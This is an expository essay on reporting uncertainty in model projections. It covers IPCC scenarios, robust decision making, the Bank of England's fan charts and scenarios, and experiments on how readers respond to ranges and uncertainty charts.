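Ranges based on past errors or expert judgement give probabilities, but some modellers refuse to assign them to inputs such as future laws, wars or inventions. They run their model under several sets of assumptions instead. The IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000, and the Bank of England published three inflation scenarios without choosing a central one in April 2026. There are good reasons not to say how likely a scenario is, but they do not justify leaving out the uncertainty band around each scenario's curve.

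### When a probability would be invented

In the outbreak example, the model gives about 9,000 cases on day 60 if the city council closes the schools on day 30 and 40,300 if it does not. Telling the council there is a 40% chance of closure would not help, because the council makes that decision. It might also decide to close the schools because of the projected 40,300 cases.

Other inputs are not chosen by anyone, but there is no useful record from which to estimate their probabilities. One expert might put the chance of a war that blocks a shipping route at 2% and another at 30%, with no data to show which is closer. In 2003 Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used the term "deep uncertainty" for cases in which the people involved do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or how to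 value the outcomes.

### The emissions scenarios of 2000

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* used six models and four storylines about population, economic growth and technology. None of its 40 scenarios assumed new policies to limit climate change. In the six scenarios that climate scientists used most, fossil fuels and industry emit between about 4 and 30 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100, compared with about 7 billion in 2000. The writing team did not assign probabilities to the scenarios or name one as the most likely.

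In 2001 the IPCC combined these scenarios with a range of climate models and projected 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming between 1990 and 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in Nature that policymakers could not judge the danger without knowing how likely the high values were. He argued that if the experts did not give probabilities, readers would supply their own, usually with less knowledge.

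An example with invented figures shows how much readers' own probability estimates could differ. Suppose three emissions scenarios lead to 2, 3 and 4 °C of warming in one climate model. A second model gives 0.7 times as much warming and a third gives 1.4 times as much, so the nine results run from 1.4 to 5.6 °C. A reader who considers every temperature in that range equally likely will put the chance of warming above 3.5 °C at 50%. A reader who considers the nine results equally likely will put it at 33%, because only three exceed 3.5 °C.

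Later in 2001 the climatologists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper also assigned probabilities to the scenarios. They treated them all as equally likely and obtained a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied to Schneider that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, but that the world's economy will go through this century only once, and people can change course. They feared that invented expert probabilities would hide the uncertainty.

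Their point about repetition would also rule out probabilities for climate sensitivity. The Earth has only one climate sensitivity, yet scientists give probabilities for it by combining evidence with judgement. Their point about choice is stronger, but it applies to governments negotiating over emissions, which control part of the input, and not to an engineer building a harbour wall. The engineer has no such control, yet by the end of the century the choice of scenario is the largest source of spread in projected temperatures over much of the world. Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions*, accept that scenarios without probabilities are useful for many purposes, but say that they are hard to use in assessing the risks that such an engineer faces.

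### Later probabilities for emissions

By the 2010s the IPCC was using four newer pathways, each named after the extra heating it would cause in 2100, in watts per square metre. Many studies presented the highest, RCP 8.5, as what would happen without further climate policy.

In 2017 Adrian Raftery, whose method the UN uses to project population, and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each country's economic growth and carbon emissions per unit of output. Their 90% range for total world emissions up to 2100 included the two middle pathways but not the highest or lowest.

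Srikrishnan and colleagues used a simple model of population, the economy and energy, which they could run millions of times without an emulator. They fitted it to more than a century of data and to three sets of expert judgements. To test it, they repeatedly held back 40 years of data and refitted the model to the rest. Its 90% ranges contained 92% to 93% of the withheld values. When they started the model from nineteenth-century data, its ranges after 1950 were too wide and it did not reproduce the rapid growth in emissions after 2000.

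Their projections largely agree with others that assume current policies, which are well below RCP 8.5, so both studies suggest that the highest pathway is unlikely. Critics had already pointed out that it requires coal to supply a growing share of the world's energy. Its defenders replied that emissions had followed it closely, although Srikrishnan and colleagues explain that the match came from emissions due to changes in land use, not from fossil fuels. They consider both sides reasonable, because an unlikely pathway can still be useful for studying severe outcomes. The scenario designers for the seventh phase of CMIP, the climate model comparison, have since judged emissions that high implausible, without giving a probability, and set their highest pathway lower.

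The calculated probabilities rest on assumptions that nobody can check yet. Before fitting the data, Srikrishnan and colleagues assumed a 2.5% chance that carbon-free energy would supply half of the world's energy by 2050. In a more pessimistic case, they assumed the same chance of this happening by 2100. They also tried low and high estimates of the remaining fossil fuels. They published four cases, each with its own probability range, but did not say how likely each case was.

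### Choosing a plan without probabilities

Lempert and his colleagues developed robust decision making, a method for people who have to act without knowing the probabilities. Planners test each plan against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, even if it is the best in none. They often measure this by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

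Suppose the city's hospital has to decide how many beds to prepare for the outbreak. The city might close the schools, change nothing, or allow a large festival on day 30. The festival would raise the growth rate to 0.12 and lead to 73,500 cases on day 60. One case in a hundred needs a bed, so the hospital will need about 90, 400 or 740 beds, respectively. Preparing a bed costs $10,000. For every missing bed, the hospital pays $20,000 to send a patient to another city.

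If the hospital prepares 400 beds and needs 740, it pays $4.0 million for the beds and $6.8 million for transfers. Preparing 740 would have cost $7.4 million, so the regret is $3.4 million. The table gives the regrets in millions of dollars. In the last plan, the hospital pays $2,000 each to keep 650 beds on standby, plus the usual $10,000 for each one it opens.

| Plan | Schools close | No change | Festival | Largest regret |
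|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 beds | 0 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 400 beds | 3.1 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 740 beds | 6.5 | 3.4 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 90 beds, 650 on standby | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The standby plan is never the cheapest, but it costs at most $1.3 million more than the cheapest plan. In this kind of test, plans often do well if people can adjust them as they learn more.

Planners can still use probabilities at the end, in a form that is easier to discuss. If the other two futures are equally likely, preparing only 90 beds has a lower average cost than the standby plan when the chance of school closure is above 73%. The hospital's managers only need to agree on whether the chance is above that threshold, not on its exact value.

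In real studies, analysts run each plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs, and a computer searches for the conditions in which the plan fails. When Lempert and David Groves did this for a water agency in southern California, they found that its plan would fail mainly if three things happened together: the climate became drier, less rain soaked into the ground and climate change reduced the supply of imported water. The agency could then watch for those conditions. The method's weakness is that the planners still choose which futures to include. If the hospital left out the festival, the analysis would show no benefit from preparing 740 beds.

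### How the Bank of England built its fan charts

The Bank of England took the opposite approach for almost thirty years, publishing probabilities that included its judgement about particular risks. *The Inflation Report projections*, a 1998 article for the Bank by Britton, Fisher and Whitley, describes how this began. From 1993 the Bank drew its inflation forecast as a line with a shaded band around it. The band's width on each side of the line was the average size of the forecast errors over the previous ten years, so it should have contained the outcome slightly more than half the time. Many readers took its edges for the highest and lowest possible values, and most attention still went to the line.

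In February 1996 the Bank replaced this with a fan chart. The dark central band has a 10% chance of containing inflation at any given date. Each pair of lighter bands, one on either side, adds another 10 percentage points, until the whole fan covers 90%. There is a 10% chance that inflation falls outside the fan.

For each date, the fan shows a bell curve whose two halves can have different widths. The Bank needed three numbers to draw it: the most likely value, the overall uncertainty and the skew. The uncertainty started from ten years of forecast errors, which the Bank then adjusted if it thought the future more or less uncertain than the past. If the standard deviation is σ₁ for the lower half and σ₂ for the upper half, then:

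average − most likely value = √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁)

Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2.5%, σ₁ is 1 percentage point and σ₂ is 1.5. The average is then 2.9%, and inflation has a 60% chance of exceeding 2.5%.

The skew came from scenarios. In 1997 several building societies became banks and gave their members windfall payments. The Bank expected people to spend only a small part of the money in the first year, but thought spending was more likely to be above that amount than below it. In such cases, its economists ran the model with the alternative assumption, and the Monetary Policy Committee, the group that sets interest rates, gave the result a weight. If faster spending would have added 1 percentage point to inflation and the committee gave it a weight of 40%, the average would have moved up by 0.4 points, as in the example above. The committee was giving weights to scenarios, which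 Grübler and Nakicenovic had thought nobody should do for emissions, though its scenarios covered only the next two years.

Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to the Bank's use of the most likely value as the central line, because the Bank's goal concerned average inflation over several years. In one example, the line would be at 2.5% even though the Bank's own probabilities implied an average of 2.9%.

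Outsiders could at least test the charts against outcomes, and the Bank's economists also did so in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues, 2005). In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) found that the fans had been fairly accurate for inflation but less accurate for economic growth. A statistical method that used only past data did better than the fans in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

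### The Bernanke review and its critics

After inflation rose far above its forecasts in 2021 and 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that other central banks had forecast about as badly. He still recommended abolishing the fan charts, which he said had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little attention from the public.

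Bernanke called past forecast errors a defensible starting point for the fans but objected to the committee's adjustments, which seemed to have little basis in data and gave a false impression of precision. The committee also adjusted the inflation, growth and unemployment fans separately, although a change in one should affect the others. The proper remedy was to run hundreds of simulations with different economic shocks, but Bernanke considered this impractical because the Bank's software was out of date and its staff had to make many adjustments by hand.

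The review recommended publishing the record of past errors and a few alternative scenarios instead. Scenarios would also help because the Bank has to base its main projection on announced government policy and market expectations of interest rates, even if the committee disagrees with them. An uncertainty band cannot correct for these assumptions. In August 2022 the Bank projected a long recession partly because it had to assume that the government would not help households with their energy bills, an assumption few people believed.

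Bank of England (2024), the official reply, accepted all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations and agreed that the fan charts had not worked well with the public. Other economists had doubts, which Aikman and Barwell collected in *The Bernanke Review*. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the committee, thought the choice of scenarios would be "even more ad hoc" than the fan charts. David Aikman asked how anyone could hold the Bank to account for scenarios, since nobody can check them against outcomes the way they can check a fan chart. Richard Barwell argued that interest rates should depend on the average of all possible outcomes, which nobody can work out from a few scenarios.

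Kate Barker, another former member, agreed that the charts had outlived their usefulness. She recalled that the committee had widened them during the financial crisis, but it never seemed the right time to narrow them. Her account supports Bernanke's complaint about the adjustments, but it doesn't support removing a range based only on past errors, and Bernanke gave no strong argument for doing so.

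The Bank soon adopted this compromise. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Bank would keep the fan charts "for now" but base them on past errors alone. The committee would describe in words whether inflation was more likely to be higher or lower than projected.

### Three scenarios and no central projection

The February edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) still had a central projection, which most of the committee considered a reasonable baseline. It showed inflation falling to about 2% in the spring. Then a conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices. The April edition (2026) presented three scenarios and no central projection. All three scenarios assumed the same path for interest rates.

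| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest oil price per barrel | $108 | $108 | $130 |
| Further effects on wages and prices | None | Modest | Strong |
| Highest inflation | 3.6% | 3.7% | 6.2% |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2027 | 2.9% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| Inflation in the second quarter of 2029 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The Bank drew each scenario as a single line. Two months later, Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, defended the old charts in *Central reservations* (2026), saying that even without them "the fan is still there", because leaving out the range does not remove the uncertainty. The published scenarios raised energy prices and their further effects together, so readers could not tell how much each contributed. Taylor showed all nine combinations of three levels of each, including those the Bank had left out.

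The Bank could have published some information about probability. According to Taylor, its staff had set the energy prices in scenario C at about the 95th percentile of the range implied by options, which are contracts whose prices depend on how far traders think energy prices may move. The April report described the scenario's energy prices only as being in the "upper tail". Taylor suggested giving the public some guidance on how likely the different outcomes are.

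In July the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) brought back a central projection, with a milder and an adverse scenario. Inflation had fallen to 2.6% in June, below what the Bank had expected in April. But energy prices then rose again, and in November the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) projected inflation of around 5% by the middle of 2027, much closer to scenario C than to B. Goodhart had warned that people would treat the middle scenario as the forecast, and anyone who did so in April planned for inflation of 3.2%.

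Former committee members still support using scenarios in such uncertain times, according to Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*. Their case is reasonable, because a projection based on the energy prices markets expected in April 2026 would also have been far too low. Scenario C at least showed what might happen if prices rose much further.

### Why a scenario still needs a band

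A scenario fixes some inputs and leaves the rest uncertain. If it assumes that the council closes the schools, nobody needs a probability of closure, but the department still doesn't know the exact growth rate. *The Limits to Growth* defended World3's single lines by saying that they were not predictions of exact values. Whether or not that defence holds, a "what if" curve can still be wrong because the model behind it is inaccurate.

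The IPCC has long treated these questions separately. Its 2021 report gives no probabilities for its emissions scenarios, but it gives a range of warming for each. For the middle scenario, its best estimate for the end of the century is 2.7 °C above 1850–1900, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 3.5 °C. Srikrishnan and colleagues treat their four cases the same way.

If only the growth rate is uncertain, the 95% range for cases on day 60 of the outbreak is 3,800 to 424,000 with schools open. If schools close on day 30 and growth is then exactly 0.05 a day, the range is 2,800 to 29,200. The hospital's regret table is misleading without these ranges, because with schools open the hospital could easily need more than 740 beds, the most that any of its plans provides.

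The growth rate before day 30 is the same whatever the council decides, so the department can run both scenarios with the same draw of that rate. Closing the schools reduces the number of cases in more than 99% of these pairs, even though the two scenarios' ranges overlap. The department should therefore publish a range for the difference as well as for each scenario. Closing the schools typically cuts the number of cases to between a fourteenth and three-quarters of what it would have been.

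The Bank of England could draw such bands too. Its past forecast errors would make the bands too wide, because they include surprises in energy prices, which a scenario takes as given. Bernanke recommended rerunning old forecasts with the energy prices, interest rates and other conditions that actually occurred, and measuring the errors that remain. Taylor describes one such rerun from the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which is part of its response to Bernanke's review. In that rerun, energy prices and other global factors explained much of the largest error, in late 2022.

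Suppose, with invented figures, that the errors in year-ahead forecasts have had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and that the standard deviation falls to 0.8 in the reruns. Scenario B's 3.2% for the second quarter of 2027 would then have a 95% range of about 1.6% to 4.8%. The Bank could publish that range without saying how likely scenario B was. It would still need to judge whether the remaining errors would be as large in an energy crisis as in the calmer years on record.

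## Why authors leave out uncertainty, and how readers respond to it

Ben Bernanke argued against the Bank of England's fan charts partly on the grounds that the public paid them little attention. Authors in other fields say they publish a single curve for similar reasons, because readers would find a range confusing, lose trust or ask for one number anyway. Researchers have tested these claims on thousands of people. In most of the experiments, a numerical range reduced trust only slightly or not at all, and people made better decisions when they knew the probabilities. But readers often misunderstand the usual ways of drawing a range.

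### How common the omission is

The broadest count of how often papers report model uncertainty comes from Simmonds, Adjei and colleagues (2022), in *Insights into the quantification and reporting of model-related uncertainty across different disciplines*. They assessed 545 papers from the end of 2019, taken from two journals in each of seven fields, and analysed 480 of them. They checked whether each paper reported uncertainty from four sources. In a model that uses temperature to explain how fast plants grow, these would be the growth measurements, the temperature measurements, the parameters and the form of the equation.

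| Source of uncertainty | Share of papers that reported it |
|---|---|
| Parameters | Nearly 100% in political science and health science, 60% in ecology |
| Model structure | At least 50% in the best field |
| The quantity the model explains | Less than 52% in every field |
| The data used to explain it | Less than 25% in every field |

No field consistently reported all four sources of uncertainty. The percentages leave out papers in which a source did not apply, such as experiments in which the researchers knew exactly who had received which treatment. The rates are generous because Simmonds and colleagues counted any reported uncertainty without judging its quality. They also found that authors in every field rarely carried the uncertainty through to their conclusions, which mostly relied on single estimates or average patterns.

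Leaving out uncertainty can change a paper's main result. In 2019 a team reported steep declines in German insects and other arthropods, which the press called an "insect Armageddon". When other researchers included uncertainty that was missing from the original model, only one of the five reported declines remained clear.

Most of the models in the audit were statistical. Simmonds and colleagues counted only 57 dynamical models, the group that includes climate and ocean simulations. For these, authors most often reported uncertainty in the output and rarely in the many inputs, so a reader might see an uncertainty band without learning which sources of uncertainty it includes.

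Charts for the public rarely show uncertainty. In *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) examined 612 charts and other graphics that six publishers, including The Economist, the Pew Research Center and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, had put online in one month. Of the 449 that encouraged readers to draw conclusions beyond the data shown, only 14 (3%) showed any uncertainty. The sample covered journalism and official statistics, so it doesn't show how often modellers leave uncertainty bands off simulation results.

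Charts forecasting COVID-19 included uncertainty much more often. *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions* (Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 84% did. The people who made these charts were also working quickly and for a worried public, so those conditions alone do not explain the 3% rate.

### What chart makers say

Hullman also surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others. About three-quarters had shown uncertainty at least once in the previous year, but over a third had done so in no more than a tenth of their charts. Nearly half had planned or tried to include it in a chart and then left it out. The survey asked why, and 85 people gave reasons:

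| Reason for leaving out uncertainty | Share of the 85 |
|---|---|
| It might confuse or overwhelm viewers | 62% |
| They did not have the information | 47% |
| They did not know how to calculate it | 26% |
| It might make the data seem questionable | 17% |

Hullman recruited the respondents on Twitter and expected them to be more interested in uncertainty than most chart makers, so the exact percentages mean little, but the order of the reasons is still informative. The most common reason is a belief about readers, which experiments can check. The next two are practical problems that come from whoever produced the numbers. For example, a newspaper's designer can't draw an uncertainty band around a projection if the modellers published only the curve.

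Hullman then interviewed 13 well-known designers and journalists. Some thought that a range requires too much patience from readers. One said that people become anxious "once they acknowledge even a small gap in something". From the survey and interviews, Hullman inferred a common line of reasoning: a chart is meant to deliver a message, the author has already checked that the message is sound, and showing the uncertainty would only obscure it.

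Readers can't see the author's checks, which weakens this reasoning. Suppose a chart shows weekly cases falling from 100 to 90. A reader who assumes that such counts are accurate to within 5 will conclude that the outbreak is shrinking, while one who assumes an error of 20 won't draw a conclusion either way. Hullman argues that readers make such assumptions with or without the author's help, and that showing the uncertainty makes their conclusions less likely to differ. Stephen Schneider similarly argued that readers of emissions scenarios supply their own probabilities when none are given.

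### Computing time, unknown errors and fragile results

Some modellers also leave out uncertainty because they object on principle to assigning probabilities to human choices, but that does not justify leaving out the uncertainty within each scenario.

Computing time is an obstacle to estimating uncertainty in the largest models. Simmonds and colleagues say that testing every parameter of a highly complex model may need more computing power than anyone has. Modellers also have to choose whether to use computing time to calculate a range or to improve the model. A finer grid, for example, lets an ocean model represent eddies, the swirling currents that a coarse grid misses. The result may be closer to the truth yet lie outside the range calculated with the coarse grid.

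This is a good reason to spend computing time on the finer grid. It also means the old range was too narrow, because it covered the parameters but not the missing eddies. Omitting a range is harder to excuse for smaller models. A hundred runs would have been enough for a rough range around World3's population curve.

Structural error is harder to deal with, and Simmonds and colleagues accept that authors cannot quantify every source of uncertainty. They recommend that each paper include a separate section, which requires no computing, listing what the authors left out, why, and how it might affect the results.

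Whether authors report uncertainty also depends on the custom in their field. Political science, health science and ecology all rely heavily on statistical models, yet authors in the first two report parameter uncertainty almost every time and ecologists only 60% of the time. Simmonds and colleagues explain that political and health scientists have a standard way of presenting it, while ecologists use many different tools and have no common standard. *Simulation models of sugary drink policies*, a review of models from health economics, epidemiology and other fields, also found no standard system for reporting on simulation models in general. The review suggests that such a system could set out common terms for uncertainty and sensitivity analysis.

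A less respectable reason is that an uncertainty analysis may undermine the results. *What can mathematical modelling contribute to a sociology of quantification?* quotes the econometrician Edward Leamer, who thought that modellers avoid sensitivity analyses because these can reveal how fragile their evidence is: "their honesty seems destructive". Simmonds and colleagues also mention that authors competing for publication and funding fear weakening their conclusions. The 17% in Hullman's survey may understate how common this motive is, since few people like to admit to it.

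### The client who wants one number

*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) defines "incredible certitude" as exact predictions and estimates that the evidence cannot support. In a leading example, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how proposed laws would affect the US federal budget. The 1974 law that created the office is usually read as requiring it to give Congress a single number, known as a score.

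In March 2017 the CBO and a congressional tax committee estimated that a bill to repeal part of Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. They wrote that the reactions of states, insurers, employers and patients were hard to predict and that they had aimed for the middle of the possible outcomes, but they gave no range. The economist Alan Auerbach had written in 1996 that estimates for tax changes were often so uncertain that an analyst could honestly report half or twice the published number. For the 2017 bill, half to twice the estimate would be about $170 billion to $670 billion.

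Manski suggests that the CBO publish a low and a high score, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of the possible outcomes. If Congress still needs one number, the office could pick it from the range by an agreed rule. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the office, told Manski in 2010 that he expected Congress to be highly displeased by any expression of uncertainty in the scores.

Advisers to companies report the same pressure. When Manski presented early work on ranges at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected: "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Economists also tell a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly responded to a forecast range with "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

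Manski considers three reasons why false precision might benefit the public. The first is that people cannot cope with uncertainty. He points out that only about 3% to 7% of people ever suffer from generalised anxiety disorder, the condition that psychologists link with intolerance of uncertainty. This figure addresses only the most extreme version of the claim, because people can dislike ranges without having a disorder. He also cites more relevant evidence from surveys, in which people give probabilities for future events in their own lives and differ widely in how uncertain they say they are.

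The second possible benefit is simplicity. A decision is easier if the decision maker assumes that one projection is true and makes the best plan for it. But the plan can turn out badly if the projection is wrong, and the effort saved may not be worth that risk. The third is coordination, because members of Congress can negotiate more easily if they all use the same score. An agreed range would also give both parties the same figures, though. Manski finds some merit in both arguments, but only in limited circumstances. He also worries that some disgruntled group will one day attack the scores as baseless, and he thinks the CBO would protect its reputation better by admitting the uncertainty first.

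Another problem with Hausman's remark is that the single number a client needs depends on the client's costs. In the outbreak example, the hospital pays $10,000 to prepare a bed and $20,000 for each bed it is short. An extra bed is therefore worth preparing if the chance of needing it is above 50%. If only the growth rate is uncertain, the hospital should prepare about 400 beds, which happens to match the health department's single projection of 40,300 cases. If each missing bed cost $50,000 instead, the threshold would fall to 20%, and the hospital should prepare about 1,110 beds. A modeller who doesn't know these costs cannot choose the right number for the client, but a client who has the probabilities can work it out.

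People who publish estimates often only assume that users want a single number. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis revises its estimates of economic growth many times but publishes them without ranges. Economists at the bureau have written that it does so because most users prefer it that way. Manski notes that the bureau could easily calculate a range from the public record of past revisions, provided that future revisions resemble past ones.

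### Does a range reduce trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether readers trust a number less when they learn it is uncertain. In the first of four online experiments, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also read a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group read the estimate without a range, but was told that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

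| Average rating, out of 7 | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain, but the drop in trust was too small to distinguish from chance. The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by one point. When van der Bles and colleagues combined all four experiments, with 4,249 people, the range lowered trust in the number by a detectable 0.15 standard deviations, and the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

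One of the experiments was about migration to Britain, a more divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but the range affected them no differently than it affected anyone else.

The researchers also ran a test on the live BBC News website. Some readers of a report on unemployment saw a rate of 3.9%, others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and a third group saw the word "estimated" without the range. Among the 1,531 readers who answered questions afterwards, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

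These experiments concerned present or past facts, and readers might react differently to a projection. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this with 2,309 people in Britain in May 2020. Some read that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, a figure from four combined models at Imperial College London. Others also read the range, 371 to 1,081. The rest read about deaths in the week just past. The range did not reduce trust in the numbers or in the people who produced them, whether the deaths were past or future. A verbal warning again made people trust the numbers less.

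However, people who saw the range around the projection rated it no more uncertain than people who saw only the single number. In an earlier experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain a number seemed. Readers may therefore keep their trust partly because they do not notice how wide the range is. An author who publishes a range without explaining it may keep readers' trust but fail to show them how uncertain the projection is.

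Kerr and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on 10,519 people in 12 countries, who read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies need hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of 7, and the effect on trust in its source was too small to distinguish from chance. The effects varied little between countries, though the range lowered trust in the number more in South Korea.

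However, Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing projected COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number. Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In discussions about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval on a graph confused women in the less educated groups and lowered their trust, while women in the more educated groups generally wanted patients to see it.

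Professionals can react badly too. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that people evaluating a planning tool felt less confident in their decisions when its forecast showed uncertainty. Also showing them how accurate past forecasts had been didn't significantly restore their confidence. The test was small, and earlier studies had found the opposite effect. A planner should be less sure of a schedule based on a poor forecast, so it is more useful to test whether people make better decisions than whether they feel confident.

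### Does a range improve decisions?

In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) asked 304 students to manage a road maintenance company in a computer simulation of 120 winter days. Each day they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a virtual budget. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, the company paid $6,000. Students who finished with enough virtual money received some of it in cash, at $1 for every $1,000.

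Salting is the better choice whenever the chance of freezing is above one in six. If the forecast is 35°F with a 20% chance of freezing, leaving the roads untreated costs $1,200 on average, which is more than the salt, even though the temperature alone suggests that they don't need it. A student who saw only "35°F" had to guess the probability.

One group saw only the temperature. Two other groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a number of days out of 100. A fourth group saw the temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt, based on the one-in-six rule. LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, so luck did not affect the scores. The students who saw probabilities made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature.

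*The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2011) summarises three experiments in which people used forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Those who saw probabilities chose correctly more often, both when they should have salted and when they shouldn't have, and trusted the forecasts more. Those who received advice but no probabilities did no better than those who saw only the temperature, although always following the advice would have given them the best expected result. People grew reluctant to act when the forecasts became less accurate, but less so if they saw probabilities.

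The task was easier than most real decisions because the probabilities were reliable and the students learned the actual temperature after every decision. A planner using a projection for 2080 has neither advantage. LeClerc also found that the order in which students saw the accurate and inaccurate forecasts affected the results, and so based most of the analysis on those who saw the accurate ones first. In an earlier study with the same kind of task, probabilities had not helped when the chance of freezing was low but still high enough to justify salting. This is a serious limitation for hurricanes and floods, where people may need to leave home even if disaster is unlikely.

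### Bands that readers misunderstand

In the road-salting game, the useful information was the probability of one event, which an error bar around the temperature would have shown less clearly. *Decision making with visualizations* describes an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people saw forecast temperatures with error bars and took the ends of the bars for the day's high and low, even though a key next to the forecast gave the correct meaning. The reviewers report the plausible explanation that people are used to seeing a high and a low in weather forecasts and assumed the bars showed them too.

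The best-known misreading concerns the US National Hurricane Center's cone of uncertainty, which has about a two-thirds chance of containing the storm's path. The cone starts at the storm's present position and widens over the next five days because errors in the forecast path grow with time. Many people think the widening means that the storm will get bigger and stronger. Padilla and colleagues cite research in which this mistake persisted even after people had learned how to read the cone.

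An uncertainty band around a projected curve has the same widening shape, but readers of a line graph are less likely to mistake its width for the size of an object. They may still take its edges as limits on what can happen, as many readers of the Bank of England's early inflation charts did. Padilla and colleagues note that published researchers in psychology, neuroscience and medicine also misinterpret confidence intervals. *Engaging with uncertainty when engagement is uncertain* describes error bars and box plots as specialised tools for readers with some knowledge of statistics.

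Whether a chart shows a 95% or a 50% band can also affect how worried people are. In October 2020 Padilla and colleagues showed each of 1,200 Californians one of 16 charts of COVID-19 deaths in their state, most of them with official forecasts, and asked them to rate the risk to themselves and others before and after seeing it. Averaged over two ways of plotting the deaths, ratings rose by 0.09 points out of 7 after people saw a chart with a 95% band and fell by 0.03 after they saw one with a 50% band. The 50% band lowered ratings on charts of weekly deaths, which were declining at the time.

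These effects were small, and the experiment measured only how people's views of the risk changed, so it can't show which chart gave them the most accurate view. But the result is a reason for authors not to choose a narrow band just because it looks tidier. A 50% band leaves out half of the expected outcomes even when the model is right, and a reader who mistakes its edges for the limits of what could happen will underestimate the danger.

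### Formats that work better

Padilla and colleagues report that people generally understand uncertainty better when they see a set of possible outcomes than when they see only a summary such as an interval. For example, forecasters can draw many possible hurricane paths instead of a cone, and people who see the separate paths do not conclude that the storm is growing.

Lines may cause a different problem by making a storm seem weaker where they spread apart. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* makes this prediction and describes an experiment designed to test it. Too many lines can also reduce trust. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes a study of COVID-19 forecasts in which trust rose as people saw more models, then levelled off and even declined as the display became more complex.

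A quantile dotplot avoids the clutter by showing a single date. It divides the probability into equal parts and draws one dot for each, so with 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. For the outbreak, the health department would plot 20 possible case counts for day 60. If one case in a hundred needs a bed and the hospital has 740 beds, it runs out above 74,000 cases. Six of the dots lie above that number, so the hospital's managers can count them and see that the chance of running out is about 30%. The 95% range for the same projection, 3,800 to 424,000 cases, shows that they might run out of beds but not how likely that is.

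The best format depends on what the reader needs to find out. The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, reviews tests of several kinds of graph. People read averages most accurately from an error bar with the average labelled, and probabilities most accurately from a cumulative curve, which shows the chance of being below or above each value. But people in one of these tests thought error bars and box plots would be more useful for making decisions than cumulative curves, so asking readers which graph they like is a poor way to choose one.

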